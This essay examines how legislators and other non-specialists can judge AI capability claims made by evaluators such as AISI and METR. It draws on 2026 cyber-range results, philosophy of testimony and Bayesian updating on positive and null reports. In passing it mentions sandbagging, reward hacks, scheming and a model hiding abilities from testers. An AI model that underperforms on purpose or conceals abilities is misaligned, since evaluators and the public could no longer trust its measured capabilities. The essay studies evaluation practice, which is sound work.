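# How non-specialists come to trust capability claims from evaluators who have tested an AI model

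## Who tests AI models, and what everyone else sees

A capability claim is a statement that an AI model can or cannot do a given task at a given level. The companies that build the most advanced models keep them on their own servers, and only a few organisations test those models closely before release. Legislators, journalists and most scientists learn what the models can do from the results these organisations publish. These readers cannot repeat the tests, so they have to decide how far to believe the results.

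On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published such a claim about GPT-6.2 Astra, a model from the American company OpenAI. AISI had built Zero Energy, a simulated company network for models to attack, which testers call a cyber range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, solved the range in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

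A reader who has only the report can know that AISI made the claim and roughly how it says it ran the test. The reader has to take AISI's word that there were twelve runs, that nobody guided the model, and that the network was as well defended as AISI describes. Even a professional hacker with an OpenAI subscription could not rerun the test as AISI ran it, because AISI used a pre-release version, between 10 and 13 November, with the model's safeguards against cyber misuse switched off. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the results do not reflect performance with the safeguards on. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. No outsider could have spotted that error from the scores.

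Philosophers use "testimony" for any statement offered as true that others may believe on the speaker's word. It covers a stranger's directions to the station as well as a witness's statements in court. AISI's post, including its charts, is testimony for anyone who cannot check the logs behind it.

Warrant is the justification a true belief needs to count as knowledge. Someone who had a hunch in October that GPT-6.2 Astra would be able to break into a hardened network was right but had no warrant. Whether a reader of AISI's post has warrant depends on AISI's competence and honesty, and perhaps also on what the reader knows about them.

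### The parties

The developer is the company that built the model and controls access to it. Developers test their own models and usually publish the results in a system card, a long document released with the model. An evaluator is any person or organization that tests a model and reports the results, and an outside evaluator is one that is not part of the developer.

Few outside groups evaluate AI models. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies AI agents, meaning models that carry out many steps on a computer by themselves. Its home page lists past partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Apollo Research looks for scheming, where a model pursues aims that it hides from the people in charge of it. Irregular tests hacking ability, and SecureBio tests knowledge of dangerous biology. All four have tested OpenAI's models (OpenAI, *Strengthening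 our safety ecosystem with external testing*, 2025). Epoch AI, a research group, combines scores from many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a single index, so that people can compare models that nobody has tested side by side.

Governments have their own testers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and some headlines still use the old name. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce. State bodies can draw on national-security expertise that a nonprofit lacks, but they do not certify systems as safe. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the name change, AISI judged the science of evaluation too new to give confident assurance that any system is safe.

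OpenAI's third-party assessors are not entirely independent of the company. OpenAI offers to pay all of them (some decline), has them sign non-disclosure agreements, and reviews what they write before they publish it.

In this report, a non-specialist is anyone who cannot run or fully assess the tests. This includes chemistry professors and members of parliament, and for the most restricted models it also includes many AI researchers.

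### What a capability test is

Evaluators start by giving the model tasks. AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a weakly defended company network in 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take humans 20 hours. Smaller tasks are often capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag".

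The evaluator also has to choose a scoring rule, which affects how capable the model appears. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) ran Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, ten times on The Last Ones. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that three runs reached the end and that the average run completed 22 of the 32 steps. Those results can accurately be described as a 30% success rate or as an average completion of 69%.

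Much of the skill in testing a model lies in elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. A model that fails on a bare instruction may succeed with a better prompt, more computing time, or a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and lets it work in a loop. Evaluators can also fine-tune a model (train it further on similar tasks) or remove its safeguards, as the AI Security Institute (AISI) did for Zero Energy with OpenAI's cooperation. Evaluators never know that they have found the best setup. In *Early lessons*, AISI conceded that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get the best performance a determined user could. A model might also detect the test and underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging. OpenAI has let some outside testers read its models' reasoning partly so that they can catch this.

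*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR tests a model. Staff first try out scaffolds and fix spurious failures on a small set of practice tasks. They then score the model on a separate, larger set, to avoid tuning the setup to the tasks that count. The model attempts each task six times, for a total of about 1,000 runs. Software and human reviewers look for reward hacks, which are runs where the model got the score without doing the task. The process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

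What comes out is a number. METR's best-known one is the 50% time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR gets it by fitting a curve to the results, which one can write as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, h is the horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from late 2025, METR put h at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that range is more than four times the bottom, which is easy to forget when the point estimate is a dot on a chart.

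The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model can work unattended. People often assume the latter, and METR addresses that misreading first in its FAQ. MIT Technology Review made a similar complaint about the chart, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). By May 2026, METR (2026) was also warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, even though it had enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still described capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

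When a model is tested only a few times, luck can affect the result, and readers can calculate how much without access to the model. If the runs are independent, 3 successes in 10 are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to about 65%, at the usual 95% confidence level, and 12 out of 12 is consistent with a true rate as low as 74%. These ranges account for chance variation but not for the possibility that the model would have done better with a better prompt or a bigger budget. For some claims, that possibility is by far the larger source of uncertainty.

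### Positive and negative claims

A positive claim is that the model can do a task, and a negative claim is that it cannot, or that tests did not find the ability. One genuine success shows that the model can do the task at least sometimes, under the conditions of the test. A sceptic has fairly few other explanations to check, such as a leaked answer, outside help or a fault in the setup. A failure has many more possible explanations. The model may lack the ability, or the tester may have used a poor prompt or stopped too early.

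In AISI's April tests, Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on operational technology (the systems that run industrial equipment). The model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range, so AISI warned that the failure did not necessarily show weakness at industrial attacks. AISI also expected scores to keep rising if it raised the limit of 100 million tokens (word fragments) that the model could process in a run. A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Because the model had changed in between, this does not prove that the April version could already do it, but anyone who concluded in April that Mythos could not solve the range was out of date by the middle of May.

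Careful evaluators limit their negative claims to what their tests can support. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR said these tasks could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities. It judged Mythos 5 "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects spanning several weeks, and said that a more confident view would take more time, more tests and more information from the developer. A narrower kind of negative claim just records what happened. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, for instance, reports that the model solved 39% of the "Hard" hacking challenges and none of the "Elite" ones. Readers can trust that result and still accept that a longer attempt might have gone differently.

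Before OpenAI released its first Astra model, it said it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the highest level on the company's scale of hacking ability. This statement describes OpenAI's evidence, and a reader who takes it to mean that the model is at Critical, or that it probably isn't, has inferred more than OpenAI said.

### Closed models and models anyone can download

Only the developer of a closed model holds its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Customers send in requests and get answers back, and the developer decides which version they use and with which safeguards, so a public product can be a poor guide to the model behind it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations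 have to apply for Mythos. If a Fable user tries to reproduce a hacking result from Mythos and fails, the failure reflects Fable's safeguards and is very little evidence of what the underlying model can do.

Other developers publish their models' weights, as DeepSeek and Qwen in China have done and OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download the model, run whatever tests they like, remove the safeguards and keep the same copy for years. If METR makes a false claim about such a model, a rival or a graduate student can show that it is wrong.

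Checking a capability claim is still difficult when a model's weights are open. METR keeps some tasks private, so an outsider cannot repeat its test exactly. When OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make gpt-oss by further training, it asked outside assessors to review its methods rather than redo the work, because few organisations outside the large labs have the infrastructure to do it. Most non-specialists will take someone's word about an open model too, but they can choose among many possible testers, any of whom can contradict the others. A closed model may have only two or three testers before release, all of whom need the developer's permission.

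### From the test to the reader

A capability claim goes through six stages: access, test, judgement, publication, press and reader. Things can go missing at any of them.

Access is what an evaluator is allowed to see and use, and it varies a great deal. For the assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 published on 1 September 2026, Anthropic gave METR (2026) ten business days with the model and let it see the model's reasoning. METR ran a small number of tests, but it based its assessment mainly on background trends and on what Anthropic told it: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a member of staff. A reader who trusts METR's assessment is therefore also trusting what Anthropic told METR.

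Evaluators have no formula for turning test scores into a claim about what a model can do, so they use judgement. METR's tests of Mythos 5 produced a list of tasks the model had solved or failed. The claim that the model is "likely unable" to automate multi-week research is an expert opinion about what those results mean for work the tests did not include.

Publication usually involves the developer again. METR (2026) drafted its summary on Mythos 5.2, Anthropic could then review and edit the text, and METR signed off on the final version. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a larger study from that November, discloses at the top that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Developers also summarise outside findings in their own documents. In its system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model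 remained well below its human engineers at AI research, and that METR's testing "was consistent with this conclusion". That sentence is accurate but leaves out that METR had also said its tasks could not bound the model's abilities.

Press coverage shortens evaluators' findings further. Computing covered AISI's April post on Mythos Preview under the headline *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. Quinn, on the Scottish technology site DIGIT, opened by saying that the jury was still out. Both had a basis in the post. Computing led with the positive claim, and Quinn led with AISI's admission that it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. Headlines can be selective with numbers too. The five hours in the headline about Zero Energy was the time of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. Constantin gives the median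 time, 15.4 hours, further down the article.

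## How taking someone's word can give knowledge

Suppose a legislator reads in an outside evaluator's report that a new closed model can find serious flaws in widely used software. She has no training in computer security and will not see the test logs. She believes the claim, and it is true. To know it, she also needs warrant, and philosophers disagree about where it comes from when a person relies on someone else's word.

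Hardly any philosophers who write about testimony think a non-specialist should believe only what she can check herself. The strictest are the followers of the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, and Hume himself called reasoning from other people's reports "even necessary to human life" (quoted in Gelfert, 2018, *Testimony*). Hume's followers and their opponents disagree about what she has to do before she believes an evaluator's report, and about what the evaluator's staff must have done before they wrote it.

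### Whether she needs reasons to trust the evaluator

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, reductionists, who follow Hume, hold that a non-specialist must meet two conditions to gain knowledge from an evaluator's claim. She must have positive reasons to think the evaluator reliable, and those reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. She must also have no unanswered reason to doubt the claim. The view is called reductionism because it reduces learning from testimony to perception, memory and inference. She sees what the evaluator wrote, remembers that such reports have been right before, and infers that this one probably is too.

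Some reductionists would let the legislator reason that most people tell the truth most of the time, so the evaluator probably did too. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady objected that nobody has checked enough facts to know that most people are truthful. To confirm what one person told her, the legislator would usually have to ask another, and then she would need a reason to trust that person. Elizabeth Fricker, a reductionist herself, thinks it a mistake to treat testimony as a single category, because people are much more reliable on some subjects than on others. For example, people are usually truthful about their pets, but that gives the legislator no reason to think that a security laboratory can tell a serious software flaw from a trivial one.

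Fricker therefore asks for reasons to trust this speaker on this subject. Such reasons are easy to get when a friend says he has a new puppy, because over the years a listener can check claims like this by visiting and seeing the puppies. The legislator could look up the evaluator's earlier work. She might find that its staff said last year that another model had found a flaw in a web browser, and that the browser's maker then released a fix. But she would learn about the fix from the browser's maker or a newspaper, which is more testimony, and could see for herself only that her laptop had installed an update.

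If reductionists apply their ban on testimony strictly, almost no non-specialist knows anything about what a closed model can do, and most people know very little medicine or history either. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, suggests that people may have more first-hand evidence than this implies. A small child can see a cat, see her father looking at it, and hear him talk about it, so she can learn by observation that people mostly talk about things they are in a position to know. Goldman does not argue hard for this point, and it helps the legislator only a little, because she has never watched an evaluator read a log.

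Reductionism does explain why she should not believe an anonymous blogger who makes the same claim about the model. Anti-reductionists have more trouble with that case because they hold, following Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid, that she may believe what she reads unless she has a reason for doubt. Reid thought that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them, and that they have some sense of when to be suspicious. Trusting testimony would then need no more prior proof than trusting one's eyes. Anti-reductionism can explain why a traveller who asks a stranger the way to her hotel seems justified in believing the answer, although she knows nothing about the stranger.

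They also have to accept some odd results. The American philosopher Jennifer Lackey imagines someone finding a notebook dropped by aliens. It seems to be written in English and to record that tigers ate some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no reason to doubt the notebook but no reason to trust it either, and Lackey thinks it would be irrational to believe it. The legislator is in a milder version of that position with an evaluator that opened last month and has no published work and no staff anyone has heard of.

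Tyler Burge gave the best-known modern version of anti-reductionism in *Content Preservation* (1993). His acceptance principle is that a person who understands something presented as true is entitled to accept it, unless she has stronger reasons not to. By this principle, the legislator may believe the report as soon as she has read and understood it.

### Whether a commercial interest is a reason for doubt

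*Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (Graham 2016) reconstructs Burge's argument for the principle. An intelligible statement is a sign that a rational being produced it, and rational beings have mostly true beliefs, so the statement is a sign of truth, though not a certain one. But rational people lie when it benefits them. Burge replies that one function of reason is to present the truth regardless of anyone's personal interests, and that a liar works against this function even when the lie benefits him. A hearer may therefore presume that a speaker is sincere, "lacking special reason to suspect that the individual is relying on special needs".

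Graham accepts the principle but doubts this defence of it, because something can have a function and still fail at it most of the time. Rabbits have a mechanism for detecting danger, and it may give more false alarms than true ones. It is still worth having, because being eaten is much worse than running for no reason. So even if presenting the truth is a function of reason, it does not follow that rational speakers usually do it. Batoon, in *Unified Agency, Rational Lies, and the Murderers at the Door*, tries to supply the missing step by arguing that lying is never rational, but that is a strong claim to accept in order to defend a principle about testimony.

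Suppose the legislator learns that the evaluator took money from the developer. OpenAI offers to pay its outside assessors, so this is an ordinary case. On a literal reading of Burge, she keeps her entitlement, because she knows only that an interest exists and has no sign that it shaped the report. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, thinks philosophers have made trust seem too easy to justify by taking strangers who give directions as their standard case. He considers situations where one party is an expert, both parties know it, and their interests differ enough to give the non-expert some reason for caution. Patients are often in this position with doctors, and drivers with mechanics. Guerrero argues that the hearer then has no automatic right to believe what she is told and must first look into the speaker's incentives and honesty.

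Guerrero has the better case here, but an interest matters more when the speaker gains from belief in the particular claim. A patient can learn from a dentist that she has a cavity even though dentists are paid for their work, but she might get a second opinion before paying for six crowns. A developer that sells security tools gains when customers believe that its model finds flaws, but it may lose when legislators believe the same thing, because they might restrict the model. The legislator in the example probably cannot work out which consideration counted for more, or whether either influenced the evaluator's staff. But she has a possible explanation of the claim other than its truth, so she is no longer entitled to accept it without further thought, although this gives her no reason to think it false.

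Under either theory, a reader who knows how evaluators get their access and their money needs positive reasons to trust them. The theories still disagree about a legislator who has never heard of the payment. In Burge's framework, as Graham describes it, she keeps her initial entitlement to believe a speaker who lies regularly, as long as she has no reason to suspect the lying. Some anti-reductionists add that a hearer must watch for reasons to doubt, and a legislator who never asks who paid for a report fails that condition.

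### Whether she can know something the speaker does not

Many philosophers add a condition about the speaker to those about the legislator. They compare testimony to memory, because a speaker cannot pass on knowledge he lacks, just as a person cannot remember what she never knew. On this view, testimony transmits warrant. If the evaluator's engineers confirmed each flaw by hand, that work supports the legislator's belief, although she has never seen it. Her warrant can be no better than theirs, so if they were guessing, their testimony gives her none.

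The report may reach her through a journalist, so it matters which speakers must know a claim for the listener to gain knowledge from it. Lackey (1999), in *Testimonial knowledge and transmission*, distinguishes a stronger thesis, that every speaker in the chain must know the claim, from a weaker one, that at least the first speaker must. The stronger thesis would require the journalist to know that the model can find the flaws, while the weaker one would require this only of the people who tested the model.

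Lackey's most famous case is a counterexample to the stronger thesis. Stella, a creationist, teaches her fourth-grade biology class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. She has read the textbooks on evolution, but her faith prevents her from believing this, so she does not know it. Her pupils believe her, and Lackey argues that they come to know it. An evaluator's press officer would be in Stella's position if they thought talk of AI hacking was hype but read out the engineers' results accurately. It would be strange if the legislator's knowledge depended on the press officer's private opinion.

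*On Testimony and Transmission* (Carter and Nickel) describes the usual reply, which is that someone earlier in the chain, such as whoever taught Stella the theory, knows that it is true, so the case does not refute the weaker thesis. *Testimony, Transmission, and Safety* (Horvath 2008) considers a still weaker thesis, that someone in the chain need only have access to a source of knowledge other than testimony, and offers a counterexample to that as well.

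Another of Lackey's cases tests the weaker thesis, because the speaker in it is the original source. An eye doctor gives a woman drops and tells her that she will not be able to rely on her eyesight for three hours. He is usually right, but this time the drops have no effect. She ignores his warning, sees a badger in the car park and later tells a friend. She has good reason to distrust her eyes, so she is not justified in believing what she sees. The friend has heard nothing about the drops. Lackey holds that the friend knows there was a badger, although the woman did not.

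An engineer evaluating a model could be in the same position. Suppose a colleague warns him that the scoring software is counting failed attacks as successes. The colleague is mistaken, but the engineer has no way of knowing that, and he publishes the result without checking. The result is correct. If Lackey is right, the legislator can learn something from the report that the engineer did not know. This is harder to accept than in the badger case, because a colleague's warning in a laboratory is often correct. If the engineer habitually publishes despite such warnings, the legislator could easily have formed a false belief. Her knowledge then seems to depend on how he usually treats warnings, even though this one was wrong.

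A listener can also fail to gain knowledge from a speaker who has it. Lackey describes a man so infatuated with a friend that he would believe anything the friend said, however strong the evidence against it. She argues that when the friend truthfully says he is moving to Brooklyn, the man believes it but does not know it. By the same reasoning, a legislator who believes every alarming statement about AI would not gain knowledge from an evaluator's alarming finding, even if the evaluator was careful.

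Together, these cases shift the focus from the speaker's state of mind to the statement itself. The legislator's knowledge seems to depend on whether the evaluator would have published the claim if the model could not find the flaws, and on whether the legislator would have noticed signs of trouble. An engineer's statements are normally reliable because of what he knows, which may be why the transmission view is so plausible in ordinary cases.

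### Knowledge spread over many people

The cases above have one speaker and one hearer, but a capability report usually has many authors. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, took his main example from particle physics, a 1983 paper with 99 authors that measured how often a beam of light produced short-lived charmed particles. William Bugg, one of the 99, told Hardwig that building the equipment and improving the accelerator took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. Five groups in different places then divided up the pictures, measured 300,000 interesting events and isolated 47 that involved charmed particles. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper.

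Testing a model takes far fewer people, but they divide the work in much the same way. One engineer may build the test network and another write the scoring software, while a security researcher confirms that the flaws are real. The director who presents the results to a committee may have done none of this work. Hardwig thought that in the physics case either people can know things "vicariously", without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding what they know, or only the community knows the result and no individual does. He left the choice to the reader. Rejecting both would mean saying that most modern science is not knowledge, which he found unattractive.

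On Hardwig's account, the legislator can have good reasons to believe that the engineers have good reasons, even though she has not done the tests, could not do them, cannot judge how good they were and may not understand the results. Hardwig insisted that her reasons are not evidence that the model can find flaws, because the case for the claim gets no stronger when she hears about it. Many people would say that a competent engineer's word is evidence in the ordinary sense, since it should change what she expects the model to do. Hardwig conceded that the dispute depends on what "evidence" means. His argument requires only that her reasons depend on the engineers' reasons. A chain of people relying on each other must therefore end with someone who has tested the model, and the case for an evaluator's claim gets no stronger however many newspapers repeat it.

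A non-specialist can ask other experts whether an evaluator is any good, but then she is relying on them. Hardwig concluded that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), a later paper, he described this kind of trust as "at least partially blind". Goldman objects to the word "blind" because it suggests that the trust has no rational justification, and non-experts can often find out something relevant. He imagines a driver resting in a parked car with his eyes closed while someone nearby calls out the make and colour of each passing car. The driver is justified in believing what he hears, unless he opens his eyes and finds that the speaker is wearing a blindfold.

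The legislator doesn't need to learn any computer security to check whether something kept the evaluator from knowing what it claims. She might read in the report's methods section that the evaluator never used the model and worked only from transcripts the developer had selected. In that case, the evaluator could not know how often the model fails, however skilled its staff are.

### How far to defer

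Suppose she finds nothing of that kind and accepts that the evaluator's staff know far more about the model than she does. She still has some reasons of her own for judging the claim. Perhaps she asked the public version to look for flaws in some software and it gave her a useless answer. Philosophers disagree about what she should do with such reasons.

Linda Zagzebski holds that an authority's word replaces a person's own reasons for or against a belief. She took the idea from Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, and Arnon Keren has defended a version of it. For example, a driver who accepts the law's authority stops at a red light without weighing the law against her hurry, though she still knows she is late. Zagzebski calls believing on authority "a demand of conscientious self-governance" and does not think it means giving up one's independence.

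The main argument for replacement is about error rates. Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, quotes Raz's version. Suppose the legislator makes up her own mind first and then leans some way towards the expert. Where she ends up agreeing with the expert, she makes mistakes at the expert's rate. Where her own view still wins, she makes them at her own, higher rate. Only by always following the expert does she do as well as the expert. Zagzebski adds some experiments on guessing. If a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise, rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People tend to guess green 75% of the time, and if their guesses do not track the actual sequence, they are right in only

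0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5%

of cases.

Lackey answers that the legislator could get the same result by weighing the expert's word against her other reasons. If she treats it as strong enough to outweigh all of them, she will follow it every time without discarding anything. She could do better by following the expert except when she knows the expert is wrong. Raz's argument assumes that she has no other relevant information, but sometimes she does. Suppose the report also states that the model shut down parliament's email for all of Tuesday during the tests, but she sent and received emails throughout that day. If the evaluator's word has replaced her own reasons, she cannot use this evidence.

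Zagzebski allows for such cases. If a doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour, the patient has grounds to stop treating the doctor as an authority. Lackey responds that the patient can see that the advice is absurd only by comparing it with what he already knows, which means weighing it against other reasons. She also asks what a hearer should do when two authorities disagree, if the word of each replaces every other reason. Her criticism seems right on both points. A reader could not choose between evaluators without comparing what they said with something else.

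Lackey treats an expert as an adviser whose word is evidence to weigh with the rest. On this view, the legislator should usually defer almost completely about the test itself. Her own failed attempt with the public version should count for very little, since safeguards may have caused the failure. But a legislator who doesn't know about safeguards may give her own experience far too much weight, which is the best practical argument for letting the expert's word replace her own evidence. That argument loses its force on questions outside the test. The evaluator's staff may know which flaws the model found but not how quickly the hospitals in her district install updates, and she may be better informed about that.

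Treating experts as advisers also changes what a legislator may ask of them. Lackey describes Matilda, a cancer doctor who was off work when a patient's scans came in. A competent colleague tells her the diagnosis but none of the details, and she passes it on to the patient. Lackey thinks Matilda knows the diagnosis but should not simply assert it as the patient's doctor, because she could not answer his questions. An evaluator's director who has read only the summary of a report would be in the same position before a committee. Anderson (2020), in *Knowledge and Assertion*, finds Lackey's cases of this kind unconvincing. Even so, a legislator who can question someone who worked on the tests has more information for judging a claim than one who receives only the conclusion.

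### Honesty and competence

Fricker once wrote that it is rational, even mandatory, to prefer an expert's judgement to one's own, "just so long as I have good ground to trust her sincerity". Guerrero quotes this and asks what happens when that ground is missing. The legislator needs the engineers to be competent enough to notice if the flaws were not real, and honest enough to say so. Evidence of one is usually not evidence of the other. For example, a list of awards for security research suggests skill, but it doesn't help her judge whether a laboratory would publish a result that embarrassed its client.

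A payment from the developer is mainly relevant to whether an evaluator is honest. It can affect competence too, because a sincere expert may be biased without knowing it and check unwelcome results more often than welcome ones. Honesty also requires more than avoiding false statements, since experts can manipulate people with a well-chosen set of truths, as Guerrero notes. For example, a report might accurately describe three serious flaws that the model found but leave out the two hundred false alarms it raised.

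The kind of trust a non-specialist needs most depends partly on the claim. If the evaluator says that the model can find serious flaws in software, the evaluator must be able to recognise such a flaw, and the software's makers may later confirm it by fixing the problem. If the evaluator says that the model cannot find them, she depends mostly on the staff's skill at drawing out what the model can do, which even an honest team may lack.

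Hardwig observed that questions about motive are more useful to non-specialists than to experts. Experts can test a biased colleague's argument on its merits, and sooner or later they will catch him. Asking who gains from a claim is one of the few checks available to a legislator who cannot test the argument herself, although it will not reveal an honest team's mistakes.

### When the evaluator lacks warrant

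The evaluator's staff may have had no good grounds for the claim. Suppose the model produced a list of flaws in a well-known program, and the staff assumed the flaws were real and published without checking. By luck, they were right. The legislator has looked into the evaluator's record, which is good, so she has done what reductionists ask, and her belief is reasonable and true. She still does not seem to know that the model can find serious flaws, because the staff would have written the same report if every item on the list had been an error. If she later learns that nobody checked, she should stop relying on the report, even though its conclusion was correct.

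An evaluator can have warrant for a claim even if no single member of its staff has all the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a United Nations commission that reported on population trends in several regions. Each member had studied only part of the subject, so nobody was justified in believing the combined result until the report came out. But the evidence existed, and the commission's procedure brought it together. An evaluator can work the same way if somebody checked each part and the parts fit together.

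Evaluators also rely on what the developer tells them, as METR did for Claude Mythos 5.1. If the developer's staff know that the model can find the flaws, and the evaluator passes this on accurately, then under the weaker transmission thesis the legislator can know it too. Her warrant then comes from the developer's tests, although she may have trusted the report because the evaluator does not work for the developer.

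## How far a report should change a reader's belief

In practice the legislator will be more or less confident that the model can find serious flaws, though so far we have treated her as either believing the evaluator or not. An evaluator's report should raise or lower her confidence, and she can use Bayes' rule to calculate by how much if she can put numbers on the evaluator's reliability.

The reader needs two numbers to work out how far a report should change her belief. The hit rate, h, is the chance that the evaluator reports the ability when the model has it. (This h is not the time horizon in METR's formula.) The false-report rate, f, is the chance that the evaluator reports the ability when the model lacks it. An evaluator whose tests do not find the ability publishes a null report.

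The rule is simplest in odds. Odds are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 50% chance is odds of 1 and a 75% chance is odds of 3. After a positive report,

new odds = old odds × h / f

and after a null report,

new odds = old odds × (1 − h) / (1 − f)

Each fraction compares how likely the report was if the model has the ability with how likely it was if the model lacks it. If the two probabilities are equal, the fraction is 1 and the report should not change the reader's belief.

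In a made-up example that describes no real evaluator, the legislator starts at even odds, h is 0.6 and f is 0.05. A positive report multiplies her odds by 12, which takes her from 50% to about 92%. A null report multiplies them by about 0.42, which still leaves her at about 30%. A positive report should therefore change her belief much more than a null report from the same people running the same tests with the same care.

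Her initial belief also matters. If it had been 10%, a positive report would raise it only to 57%. If it had been 90%, perhaps because last year's models could almost do the task, it would still be 79% after a null report. Two legislators who read the same report and trust the evaluator equally can therefore reasonably disagree about the model.

### Why weak tests hurt negative claims more

The table shows how her belief changes as the hit rate falls, if she starts at even odds and the false-report rate stays at 5%.

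| Hit rate | Belief after a positive report | Belief after a null report |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 5% |
| 60% | 92% | 30% |
| 30% | 86% | 42% |
| 10% | 67% | 49% |

An evaluator that misses the ability 70% of the time can still make a convincing positive claim, because it rarely reports an ability that isn't there. But its null reports, which say it found no ability, should change a reader's belief very little. To make them convincing, the evaluator has to get better at finding abilities, since making fewer false reports would not help much. If an evaluator had a hit rate of 60% and never made a false report, a reader would still see a 29% chance that the model has the ability after a null report.

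The same asymmetry appears in medicine. *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) compares the argument that a drug is toxic because a test found a toxic effect with the argument that it is safe because the test found none. If the drug is equally likely to be toxic or safe beforehand, and the test beats guessing, the positive argument is stronger whenever the test is better at clearing harmless drugs than at catching toxic ones. The evaluator in the example clears 95% of models that lack the ability and catches 60% of those that have it. If the legislator had put the chance that the model had the ability below about 31% before reading the report, she would be surer of her conclusion after a null report than after a positive one, but mainly because she was already fairly sure the model lacked it.

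People seem to discount negative evidence a little. Hahn and colleagues asked 73 students and staff at Cardiff University to rate short arguments from 0 to 10, on topics such as privatising public transport. Positive arguments averaged 4.5 and negative ones 4.3. The source mattered far more. Arguments from reliable sources averaged 5.6 and those from unreliable sources 3.2. The experiment gave participants no hit rate, so it cannot show whether they discounted negative arguments enough. For a test that often misses capabilities a model has, a discount of 0.2 points would be much too small.

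Ignoring null reports altogether would also be a mistake. *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) holds that the textbook examples of this argument, long listed as a fallacy, are merely weak. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) shows that absence of evidence is evidence of absence whenever someone has searched and the search was more likely to turn something up if the thing was there. For example, a lack of bear tracks in the snow around a cabin is some evidence that no bear came by. Similarly, a null report counts against the ability whenever h is greater than f, and the size of the gap determines how much.

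Stephens adds a friend who likes to cover up bear tracks. Once the owner of the cabin knows about the friend, clean snow is no longer evidence about whether a bear came by. Similarly, if a model hid an ability from every tester, a report that found no sign of the ability would be equally likely whether or not the model had it. The same is true if the evaluator never ran the relevant test. Readers can easily overlook this second case, since a long report on hacking may contain nothing on biology, and that omission is not evidence about what the model can do in biology.

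Readers can also go wrong in the other direction, by taking a failure to rule something out as evidence for it. The standard example is arguing that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. Hahn and colleagues found that people sometimes accept this kind of reasoning, depending on the record it relies on. Students were fairly convinced (6.2 out of 10) that a book was on the library shelf because nothing in the catalogue indicated otherwise, presumably because they expected the catalogue to be complete. Similarly, OpenAI's statement that it could not rule out that its first Astra model had reached "Critical" should raise a reader's belief that the model is at Critical only to the extent that OpenAI could have ruled this out for a weaker model.

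### When the report may have nothing to do with the facts

The hit rate and false-report rate describe an evaluator whose conclusions follow from its tests. The legislator may suspect that they don't, for example because a bug scrambled the scores or someone settled on the conclusion in advance.

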